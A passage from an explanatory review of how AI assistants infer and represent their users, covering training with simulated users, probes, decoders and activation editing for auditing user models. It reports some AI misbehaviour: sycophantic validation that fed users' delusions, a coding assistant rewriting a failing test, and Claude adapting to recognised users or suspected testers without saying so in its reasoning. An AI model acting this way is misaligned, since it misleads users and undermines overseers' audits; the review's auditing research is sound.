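Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate the assistant in 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant was an oracle that always recommended the flight the user was about to choose. In the other, it was the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The training data contained only the conversations, not the user's weights or the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities.

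| Accuracy after five rounds (%) | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37.0 | 61.0 | 75.5 |
| Hotels, not in the training data | 36.7 | 53.4 | 66.1 |
| Web shopping, not in the training data | 54.0 | 61.1 | 72.6 |

(These are regression estimates, apparently with Gemma as the reference model.)

Models trained either way kept improving as they saw more choices, but those trained on the guesses did better, probably because the right answers depend on information the student doesn't have. In the example above, the two remaining users choose different flights in the second round, so after the same history an oracle would recommend one flight in half of the training conversations and the other in the rest. The Bayesian Assistant always makes the same recommendation after the same history. A student trained on right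 answers could learn which choice is most probable and do at least as well if it had unlimited data, but the conflicting labels make the pattern harder to find in a few thousand conversations.

Qiu and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. A model trained on right answers with 40% random errors barely beat the untrained one, so wrong answers did not help just by keeping the model from memorising its training data. The improvement also did not depend on the Bayesian Assistant passing on its correct assumption that all 624 users are equally common. When the researchers gave it other starting probabilities, including ones opposed to Gemma's assumptions about travellers, models trained on its answers still did far better than the untrained model.

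Web shopping is the most useful of the three tests because it has real products with long descriptions, and a Bayesian Assistant for it would be hard to write. The students had learned only about flights, yet they did much better than the untrained models. Training directly on shopping conversations worked better still. For Qwen, the difference between training on guesses and training on right answers was not significant in web shopping.

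Qiu and colleagues also used the Bayesian Assistant for ordinary preference training. With DPO, they got similar results for Gemma, using the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation as the preferred response and a random flight as the rejected one. Training Gemma on the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the user's preferences also helped, but improved its recommendations less than training on the conversations did. Training on both did best and came close to the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy. Separate supervision on the user's preferences can therefore improve a network's inference even when the finished network has no separate user model.

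Qiu and colleagues tested how much an explicit user model would still help at answering time. They asked the models to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and a separate program then computed a recommendation from the ratings. Before training, the computed recommendations were generally better than the models' direct ones. After training, the gap was much smaller for Gemma and Llama, because both had become far better at choosing flights directly.

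### Students and teachers with real users

Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people state their preferences about flights and then choose flights in five rounds. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people want cheap flights, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices. The models that had learned from guesses beat those that had learned from right answers, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families.

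The trained networks also did better with real people than the Bayesian Assistant they learned from. The participants' choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, and the Bayesian Assistant's rule doesn't allow for mistakes, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences, much as a clumsy action could nearly rule out the right house in Minecraft. The networks only approximate the rule, which seems to have made them more tolerant of mistakes. With simulated users who chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time, the trained Gemma was again more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. A rule that allowed for mistakes might have closed the gap, so the result doesn't count against explicit models in general.

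### A teacher that can read the user's mind

Nobody can list every state of mind of a person who wants advice about a bereavement or a change of career. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, avoid having to infer the user's state by inventing it. At each turn, a language model does three things:

1. it updates a written record of the user's state, including unresolved goals, values, trust in the assistant, mood and current concerns;
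2. it writes the user's next message on the basis of that record;
3. it writes the assistant's reply, again with access to the record.

The reply feeds into the next update, so a clumsy answer can reduce the user's trust. GPT-4o-mini plays both the user and the assistant, and the paper calls the assistant the Oracle. The students, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learn to reproduce the Oracle's replies from the conversation and a fixed description of the user, without the changing record. About 60% of the 8,244 training examples are questions about the user instead of replies, and the students answer these without the record too.

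For the replies, Wang and colleagues show that an ideal student would learn

P(reply | conversation) = Σₛ P(reply | conversation, s) × P(s | conversation)

where s is the user's state. This is the formula for the explicit design, applied to the training data, and the student has to learn only the total. It also inherits the formula's blind spot about questions, since the replies of an Oracle that can read the user's mind give it few useful questions to copy.

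For the failing test, the Oracle gives every programmer the right edit. If nothing in the conversation shows which edit a programmer wants, a student that imitates the Oracle perfectly will choose between the edits at random, in the same 60–40 split as the programmers' preferences. This satisfies fewer programmers than always repairing the code. A teacher limited to the student's information would either always repair the code or ask which edit the programmer wants.

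The next table compares the trained student with other methods. The PersonaMem benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of whether a model uses what it has learned about a person, and PrefEval tests whether it follows preferences that came up earlier. All figures are percentages.

| Model | PersonaMem-v1 | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval, writing replies | PrefEval, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 49.9 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 62.0 |
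| The same with Mem0, a store of memories | 54.3 | 39.8 | – | – |
| The same with HumanLM | 38.1 | 27.3 | 43.6 | 78.5 |
| The same trained with Mind2Dialogue | 56.4 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.5 | 49.2 | 90.8 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6 | 37.3 | 21.1 | 84.6 |

The student, which had no stored memories, slightly outperformed the same model with a store of memories to consult. It also beat GPT-4o-mini, which wrote its training data, on three of the four tests. The Oracle's extra knowledge may explain these results, but so may practice, since the student trained on thousands of replies adapted to a particular person, and some of its training questions had the same format as PersonaMem's. GPT-5-mini, which did not have this training, was ahead on every test.

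Wang and colleagues did not train a student on replies from an assistant that couldn't read the record, so the benefit of the record is unknown. They argue that such an assistant would have to guess the user's state, and that its mistakes would end up in the training data. In the flight experiment, students learned more from a teacher that had to guess, which is a reason to doubt that reading the state is always better. But that teacher drew the best possible conclusions from the evidence. A language model playing an assistant would not, and its bad guesses could make it a worse teacher than one that can read the state.

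Training that improved a model's replies did not always improve its understanding of people. On BigToM, a test about what characters in short stories believe and will do, training raised Qwen's scores by 13.0 points on beliefs and 7.5 on actions, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 24.8 and 17.8. OLMo-3-7B's scores fell by 8.2 and 7.0 points, even though the share of its replies that followed the user's preferences rose from 52.5% to 79.1%. AutoToM, a method that models the character's mind explicitly when answering, raised Qwen's BigToM scores by less than training did (9.3 and 5.8 points), but it did better than training on ToMi, an older test of the same kind (85.5% against 82.3%).

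Training on the replies and training on the questions also had different effects. With Llama, training on the replies alone raised the share of answers that followed the user's preferences from 24.5% to 66.0%. After training on the questions alone, the share was 22.7%, although the score on PersonaMem-v2's multiple-choice questions rose from 23.9% to 38.6%. The two training sets differ in size, but Zhao and colleagues saw a similar gap when they rewarded only the profile.

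### Rewards from simulated users with hidden goals

A simulated user can provide a reward instead of replies to copy. This frees the assistant from a teacher that never needs to ask anything. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal g, such as a program that the user wants written. The assistant sees only the user's messages. To score a possible reply m, the system simulates how the conversation might continue and computes

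MR(m | history, g) = E[ R(history, m, simulated continuation; g) ]

which the paper calls the multiturn-aware reward. R adds a score for reaching the goal to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts up to 1 for the amount of text the user has to read and write. To save computation, the simulation can stop after a few turns.

In the failing-test example, the assistant is rewarded for asking "has the requirement changed?" because, in the simulated continuations, the programmer answers and the assistant makes the right edit. The hidden goal determines both what the simulated user says and what counts as success. The assistant never receives a label for the goal, so any inference about it has to develop inside the network.

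Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions.

| Task and measure (%) | Unmodified | Prompted to ask | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the intended text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share of programs that pass the tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: share of correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

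The paper's headline 18.5% improvement is the average relative gain over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, for instance from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but interactivity was also part of the training reward. The better evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time.

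### Mistakes inherited from simulated users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how well training with simulated users carries over to real ones. An assistant trained with a language model that merely played a user earned higher rewards from that simulator, but real users preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (give or take 4.2 points), which is no better than chance. They preferred another assistant, trained with a simulator that had learned from human data, to the untrained one 58.1% of the time and to the first assistant 57.3% of the time. CollabLLM's simulator was also a language model playing a user, and real users did benefit from the resulting assistant. This kind of simulator can therefore be good enough for some tasks, but a developer can find out only by testing the assistant with people.

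Simulated users often explain themselves more fully than real ones do. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with forthcoming users succeed less often when users leave things out, and that training with less forthcoming users does not by itself solve the problem. On one benchmark, agents trained with less forthcoming users showed a smaller drop in performance when users said less, but only because they had done worse with forthcoming users to begin with. The paper suggests that an agent needs to keep track of what the task requires and what is still missing, and the training method it proposes makes that tracking explicit.

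Simulated users can also be too easy to persuade, and an assistant trained with them may learn that pressure works. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UserLM-R1*, built a simulator that tracks its goals, trust and patience before each reply and is trained to resist manipulation. They report that sales and hiring agents trained with it did better than agents trained with DeepSeek-R1 playing the user, especially with assertive buyers on a budget. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on 13 categories of realistic user behaviour, which raised their score on one test of realism from 73.9 to 80.2. Such scores measure only the simulator, but its value depends on the assistant it produces, as the experiment with real users illustrates.

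Errors of this kind are hard to find in the finished assistant because it has no separate user model to read or edit. Anyone can see that the Bayesian Assistant has ruled out every user who cares about duration, and put those users back. With a network trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, a person can only ask it about the user's preferences or try to interpret its activations, and its answers are not always reliable. After training, Gemma and Llama rated users' preferences more accurately, but Qwen's ratings did not improve, even though its recommendations did, so its recommendations evidently drew on something that its ratings did not reflect. A user can still correct the assistant by stating a preference in the conversation, provided the assistant acts on it. A developer who discovers that the simulated users were too patient or too quick to agree has to change the simulator and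 retrain the assistant.

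## Inspecting and correcting what an assistant assumes about its user

Suppose a coding assistant rewrites a test because it assumes that the programmer thinks the requirement has changed. If the programmer thinks nothing of the kind, they will want to find that assumption, correct it and get a repair next time. Whether they can do so depends on three properties of the assistant's user model:

1. It is complete, meaning that it contains every assumption about the user that affects the response. If two conversations differ only in what they reveal about the user, and the user model comes out the same for both, the assistant should respond to both in the same way.
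2. The response depends on it, so a relevant change to the user model changes what the assistant does.
3. Edits are selective. Replacing "thinks the requirement has changed" with "thinks the test is right" should lead the assistant to repair the code. It should not also make the assistant explain the code as if to a beginner.

An audit can test for each of the three properties without knowing whether the user model is accurate. Users can easily correct an inaccurate model that has all three, but even an accurate model gives them no control if the assistant ignores it.

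A program that computes its response only from a user model and the present task has the first two properties by design. The Bayesian Assistant for flight bookings works this way, carrying only its 624 probabilities from one round to the next. Most assistants built on language models read the conversation along with a written profile, so they can infer things about the user that the profile omits. A designer could hide the conversation from them, but their responses would probably get worse, as predictions of book ratings did when a model read only BLUE's profile of the user.

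The evidence that responses depend on written user models is mixed. The models Ruan and colleagues tested did worse when given another user's beliefs, so they were using the text, but agents often failed to act on arrangements their users had explicitly agreed to.

### Written records in a current product

*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes several ways that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, gets information about its user. When someone is logged in to an Anthropic account, the program adds the account's e-mail address to the text that the model reads. It also has text files, including one called CLAUDE.md, that accumulate facts about the user across sessions. The user can open and edit these files.

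The files are readable and persistent, but they don't contain everything the model can learn about the user. The model receives the user's e-mail address whatever the files contain. It may also find the user's name in the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and can recognise some authors from their writing style alone. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, Claude behaved differently towards people it recognised, and the pattern was similar when an e-mail address was the only clue. Deleting every memory file would therefore not have removed the assumption. The memory index in these experiments also pointed to a second file about the user, which Claude never opened, so correcting a mistake there would have had no effect.

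Written records have a practical advantage when people exercise their legal rights. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. A company can show a user a written profile and change a sentence in it, but it cannot show an assumption that exists only in a network's activations until someone builds a tool to read them.

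### Asking a model what it assumes

An auditor can also ask the model what it assumes about the user. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* to study why models so often tell users that they did nothing wrong. In one version, the model lists its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. When one user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed by needless exclusivity, 0.3 that they suspected they were in the wrong and wanted reassurance, and 0.2 that they resented social rules. In the other version, the model scores nine fixed assumptions from 0 to 1, such as that the user wants validation, wants information or is right.

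Annotators found these statements fairly sensible. For each of 90 prompts, they chose the best of three statements that a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth. They picked the top-ranked statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' scores agreed somewhat better with annotators' ratings. When annotators rated one prompt high on an assumption and another low, the largest models gave the first a higher score about 72% of the time.

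An auditor can also use scores to follow an assumption through a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues scored eight transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from six people who suffered severe psychological harm as a chatbot reinforced their delusions. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for how much the users seemed to want support and agreement rose as the conversations went on, while Llama-70B's fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

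A model's description of its user may be sensible but only weakly related to how the model normally answers. Cheng and colleagues found that responses validated users more when the model had scored their need for emotional support higher (a correlation of 0.62). But the model wrote those responses after stating its assumptions, and stating them could make its responses more sycophantic than usual. An auditor who asks about assumptions first may therefore see a different answer from the one the user would have seen. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation avoids this, but the auditor then has to show that the statement in the copy explains the answer in the original. The two can be inconsistent, as Qwen's ratings and recommendations were in the flight experiment.

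An accurate statement of what a model assumes can reveal that the model is wrong about what its user expects. Cheng and colleagues asked one group of people what kind of support they would expect if they asked an AI system a question, and another group what kind of support the person asking was seeking from other people. On 48 statements that hint at a wish for reassurance, 58% of the answers about AI were for reassurance or empathy rather than objective advice, compared with 94% of the answers about people. On 50 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the figures were 54% and 68%. The models gave high scores for validation-seeking, averaging more than 0.72, in line with what people expect of one another.

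The two groups answered slightly different questions, since a person may want reassurance from an AI system without expecting to get it. A further task reduces this problem by asking annotators what the author of a message wanted. They saw more requests for information and practical help when told the message was sent to an AI. An assistant that learned from conversations between people may therefore need correcting even when it interprets the words as another person would.

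### Adaptation that the model does not mention

Many assistants write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might show an auditor what they assume about the user. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 280 user identities, split equally between well-known people in AI, invented names at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and invented members of the public. For each identity, Claude received about 100 items on each of four tasks: predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading a response and handling a request that might be harmful. The right answer did not depend directly on the user's identity in any of the tasks.

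The average shifts were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users.

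Claude mentioned recognising the user in its reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. But most of the drop in confidence remained when they switched reasoning off, so this adaptation does not need written reasoning.

Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity and four controls. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, but their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models and mentioned the user in 63% of its traces.

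Written reasoning records some assumptions better than others. When the prompt described an unknown user as someone who tests models for misaligned behaviour, Claude discussed the user's identity in up to 25% of responses for some identities. Switching reasoning off also reduced the shifts in its answers much more for these users than for recognised people. Assumptions based on a stated fact may pass through the written reasoning more often than those based on a familiar name. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the present effects, though Zhong and colleagues consider them relatively benign and measured answers to fixed prompts rather than performance on real work.

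### How a probe works

Because models leave assumptions out of what they write, researchers also look for them in the activations. At each layer, a network turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

reading = v·h + b

Here v is the list of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect many conversations, label each with the property of interest and choose the weights that predict the labels best. They can then use the same weights to edit the activations:

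h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the edit, and the network continues its computation from h′. The probe's new reading is v·h + b + α(v·v). Since v·v is positive, a positive α always raises the reading, even if the response stays the same. An auditor therefore has to check the response to tell whether the edit worked.

The edit also changes the reading of any other probe, with weights w, by α(v·w), unless v·w is zero. Suppose h is (2, 1) and a probe with weights v = (0.6, 0.8) measures whether the programmer thinks the requirement has changed. A second probe, with weights w = (1, 0), measures how experienced the programmer is. Both readings are 2. An edit with α = −3 changes h to (0.2, −1.4). The first reading falls to −1, as intended, but the second falls to 0.2, so the assistant may now treat an expert as a beginner.

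*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for ordinary users. It used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. To train the probes, Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with users of each kind. After the user's last message, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probe on the activations at its final word. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

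Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk whether such a probe detects a trait of the user or only the user's words. If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe predicts that they are wealthy, but it might only have learned that the car's name goes with the word "wealthy". Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes do more than pick up the raw text. Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly. They added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the same sentence with "not" to a prompt, and did the same for their other assumptions. The readings differed in the expected direction for all but two of their 63 probes, even though the two sentences are almost identical. This is some evidence that probes respond to meaning as well as to individual words.

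The labels also determine what a probe finds. Cheng and colleagues trained most of their probes on scores from a model other than the one being probed. For Llama-8B, scores from Llama-70B produced the best probes, and Llama-8B's own scores were too poor to be useful. A successful probe of this kind shows that Llama-8B's activations contain enough information to predict Llama-70B's scores, but not that Llama-8B makes the same assumption about the user. Cheng and colleagues caution that the probes do not establish a unique internal assumption and may pick up features of the language that correlate with it.

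Probes trained on artificial users can fail on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained one set on prompts with short added cues about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations. (Macro-F1 gives each category equal weight, and a perfect probe scores 1.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on the prompts with cues. Part of the drop may come from a difference in labels, which are the cues themselves for the artificial prompts but the model's own answers about the user for natural conversations. Still, the result suggests that monitors trained on scripted users may be unreliable on real ones. Such errors can matter a lot, because the intent that a model attributes to its user can affect whether it refuses a request.

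### Decoders that describe activations in words

A probe can answer only the question for which researchers trained it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a second language model, called a decoder, to take in another model's activations and answer open-ended questions about them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, adapted the method to user models at Transluce, an organisation that studies how to inspect AI systems. They proceeded in four steps:

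1. They generated descriptions of users, covering 80 attributes, and requests whose answers depend on those attributes. One description is of someone who exercises a few times a month, and the request that goes with it asks how many calories to eat per day.
2. They kept only the pairs for which the model's response fitted the description, as judged by other language models.
3. They recorded the model's activations while it read the request. They left out the activations from the description itself, so that the decoder could not simply read the attribute there.
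4. They trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the user from those activations.

The second step relies on what Choi and colleagues call a revealed belief, the assumption that a model's behaviour implies. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the assistant names an office in Tokyo, it has treated that person as living in Japan. This is a better target than the user's true nationality because an audit aims to find out what the assistant assumes, including its wrong assumptions.

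In real conversations from PRISM, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. It matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. For Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder matched the actual gender only 47% of the time, which is poor for an attribute with two common values, but two ways of asking the model directly did far worse, at 26% and 6%. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models grow more capable. However, gender is a sensitive topic, and models may avoid stating a guess. Asking the smaller model about other attributes often worked well.

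A decoder is a large network, so an auditor has to trust its answers or find a way to check them. Choi and colleagues identified 14 neurons (individual units in the network) that made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to treat its user as French. As they increased the activity of these neurons, the decoder's answers followed the change in the model's behaviour reasonably closely, although its training had included no such edits. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by having the decoder work from a small set of learned concepts, which ties its answers more closely to the activations.

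All these methods have been trained on examples for which researchers knew, or could infer, what the activations should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove that requirement. At Anthropic, they trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training loss is

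‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. A description that omits something important makes h harder to rebuild, so the first model learns to include it. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals, which means that even a good description leaves out part of what the network has computed.

The method works on Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, and can reveal what the model has inferred about a user's gender or occupation. It also helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently assumed the user's first language was Russian, and references to Russian appeared well before the reply began. One such request mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then found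 the likely source of the assumption in training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language.

These descriptions often contain invented details. A passage about Korean historical records, for instance, can produce a description naming a source that isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several points in the text. An auditor can therefore use the descriptions to form a hypothesis, but needs other evidence to confirm it.

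### Whether edits do what they are meant to do

A probe that reads an assumption more accurately may be worse at changing it. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. These read the user's attributes slightly less accurately than the first set but were better for changing the chatbot's assumptions. For each attribute, the researchers asked the chatbot 30 questions under opposite settings, such as a male and a female user. GPT-4 correctly identified which answer came from which setting on 93–100% of questions with the second set and 80–93% with the first.

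Choi and colleagues found a larger gap between reading the model's assumptions about the user and editing them. They adjusted the activations step by step until the decoder gave a different answer about the user. When the decoder was connected to every layer, these adjustments also changed the model's behaviour for most pairs of attribute values. A decoder connected to one middle layer read the attributes about as accurately, but adjusting the activations to change its answer affected the model's behaviour much less. A control panel that used this decoder could show the user's correction while the assistant behaved much as before.

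Changing only the intended behaviour is harder. When Cheng and colleagues reduced the assumption that users want validation or emotional support, Llama models' replies became less validating. The score from a reward model, used to measure general quality, fell by at most about 10% within the range they recommend. Directly editing sycophancy reduced it by a similar amount, but quality fell by more than 50% in the worst case. This supports correcting the assumption behind a behaviour instead of suppressing the behaviour.

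One edit, which strengthened the assumption that the user wants objectivity, made the replies more evasive instead of less, perhaps because the model treated a direct opinion as less objective. The edits also had little effect on false beliefs about cancer, which a model can correct only if it knows the medical facts.

The method of Holmov and colleagues trains reading and editing together. It uses two copies of a model with fixed weights. The first copy reads the conversation, and a matrix A compresses its activations into the 128 numbers. The second copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user. A matrix B converts the 128 numbers back to full length, and the result is added to the second copy's activations. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match those the model gives after reading the whole conversation. The 128 numbers must therefore contain everything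 the second copy needs to know about the user.

Edits through these numbers changed more answers about the targeted attribute than edits to the raw activations did. The share of answers changed was 57 percentage points higher in Llama, but only 23 points higher in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B. Training helps to explain the difference, because the researchers trained B to change answers to exactly this kind of question, while the raw edits had no such training.

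The side effects on other attributes may occur because the directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors and interaction style are nearly the same. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.91 (1 would mean identical), so moving the activations one unit along one direction also moves them, on average, about 0.91 units along another. A user who corrected the assumption that they distrust AI could find that the assistant also expected them to be chattier and more forgiving of mistakes.

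Most of the evidence for edits comes from small open models, as the table shows.

| Method | Where it read assumptions about users | What the edits changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, Chen and colleagues | LLaMa2Chat-13B | ordinary responses |
| Probes, Cheng and colleagues | Llama 8B and 70B | how sycophantic responses were |
| Decoder, Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | behaviour of the 8B model |
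| 128 numbers, Holmov and colleagues | three models with 7–8 billion parameters | mainly answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | rhymes and beliefs about rewards |

The evidence for reading therefore includes a large commercial model, but the evidence for editing assumptions about users does not. All these tools also need access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model unless its developer provides that access.

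### Putting users in control

Chen and colleagues tested their probes with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, who asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. A panel beside the conversation showed the chatbot's estimate of each attribute and its confidence. In one version, participants could also change an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' accuracy on artificial conversations. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The study is too small to explain this difference, but a model's default assumptions could contribute to such a gap. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors in their own, newer models, the result corresponded, with low confidence, to a middle-income European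 man.

The panel was informative even when the chatbot was wrong about the user. One man who had not mentioned his gender kept receiving suggestions for dresses. The panel showed that the chatbot assumed he was a woman, so he could see what to correct.

Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0). Five would rather use the controls than type a long description of themselves. For a belief about one task, users would probably rather type, since a programmer can type "the test is right" faster than they can find a control for it. Seven participants worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. One participant still preferred a visible, adjustable user model to a hidden one.

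Nearly half of the participants used the panel to uncover biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, the same setting led it to claim there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before the edit. These edits fail the test of selectivity, because a lower income might justify a cheaper hotel but does not change the length of the trip or which flights exist.

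Three participants received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers with the male setting, and was sad that the setting did not match who she was. Correcting the user model could not help her, because it was already correct when set to female. In the explicit design's formula, the fault was in P(action | state, m), which describes how the assistant responds to a known kind of user, so only a change to the assistant itself could fix it.

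## How each design goes wrong

In both designs, the assistant must infer what users mean from their behaviour alone, which fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A programmer who edits a failing test may want correct software and think the test is out of date, or may only want a passing build. Users can correct a mistaken user model because they know what they meant.

### What behaviour leaves open

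Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p, which includes the person's skill, habits, biases and false beliefs, turns those values into behaviour. The person's policy π is p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knew π completely, and so could predict everything the person would ever do, could work out R.

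Knowing a user's policy π isn't enough to infer their reward function R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and still produces π. More observation doesn't help, since the observer can already predict every action. The table gives four explanations of the same edit.

| The programmer's goal | How the goal leads to an edited test |
|---|---|
| Software that meets its requirements | The programmer thinks the test is out of date and acts sensibly |
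| A passing build | The programmer acts sensibly |
| None | The programmer edits failing tests out of habit |
| Software that fails its requirements | The programmer thinks the test is out of date and does the opposite of what would serve the goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, even though they look absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone, and "no goal, just this policy" is about that short. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so the fourth explanation is about as simple as the first.

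The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases exactly. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation is longer but do not prove it, and their results assume a "reasonable" programming language.

They conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions cannot be learned from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

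An ordinary assumption about what people know can help reveal what they want, but the assumption can be wrong. Suppose half of all programmers edit a test that the specification confirms is right, and that programmers do what their goals and beliefs call for 90% of the time. If they have all read the specification, these figures are consistent with half wanting correct software and half wanting only a passing build (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5). But if only half have read it and the others think the test is out of date, the same figures are consistent with everyone wanting correct software. A million more records of this kind would not distinguish the two cases.

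A log of who opened the specification would help if people who open a file also take in what it says, and asking them would help if they answer honestly. These assumptions are mild, so the theorem doesn't make it hopeless to infer what users want, but it does mean that an inference can fit all the data and still be wrong. In an explicit design, the designers write many of the assumptions into the human model. Preference training also makes assumptions, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters' choices follow their values apart from random noise.

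Language models seem to learn many of the assumptions people share. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. She says Gemini can now infer that the person probably cares about it. She still worries that developers can't reliably turn such knowledge into a training target. In one of her examples, a model gave the opposite answer to a moral question when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation.

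### When the model of people is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between what a model assumes about people and how they behave. The Minecraft assistants that trained with flawless simulated builders had this problem. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a less obvious kind, in which the system is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they haven't noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

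The robot uses a standard formula for noisy choice:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(c′; θ))

Here c is the choice, θ is what the person values, r is the value of each option given θ, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. The sum covers every option c′ in C, the set the person is assumed to have considered. The robot has to guess C because it sees only what the person chose.

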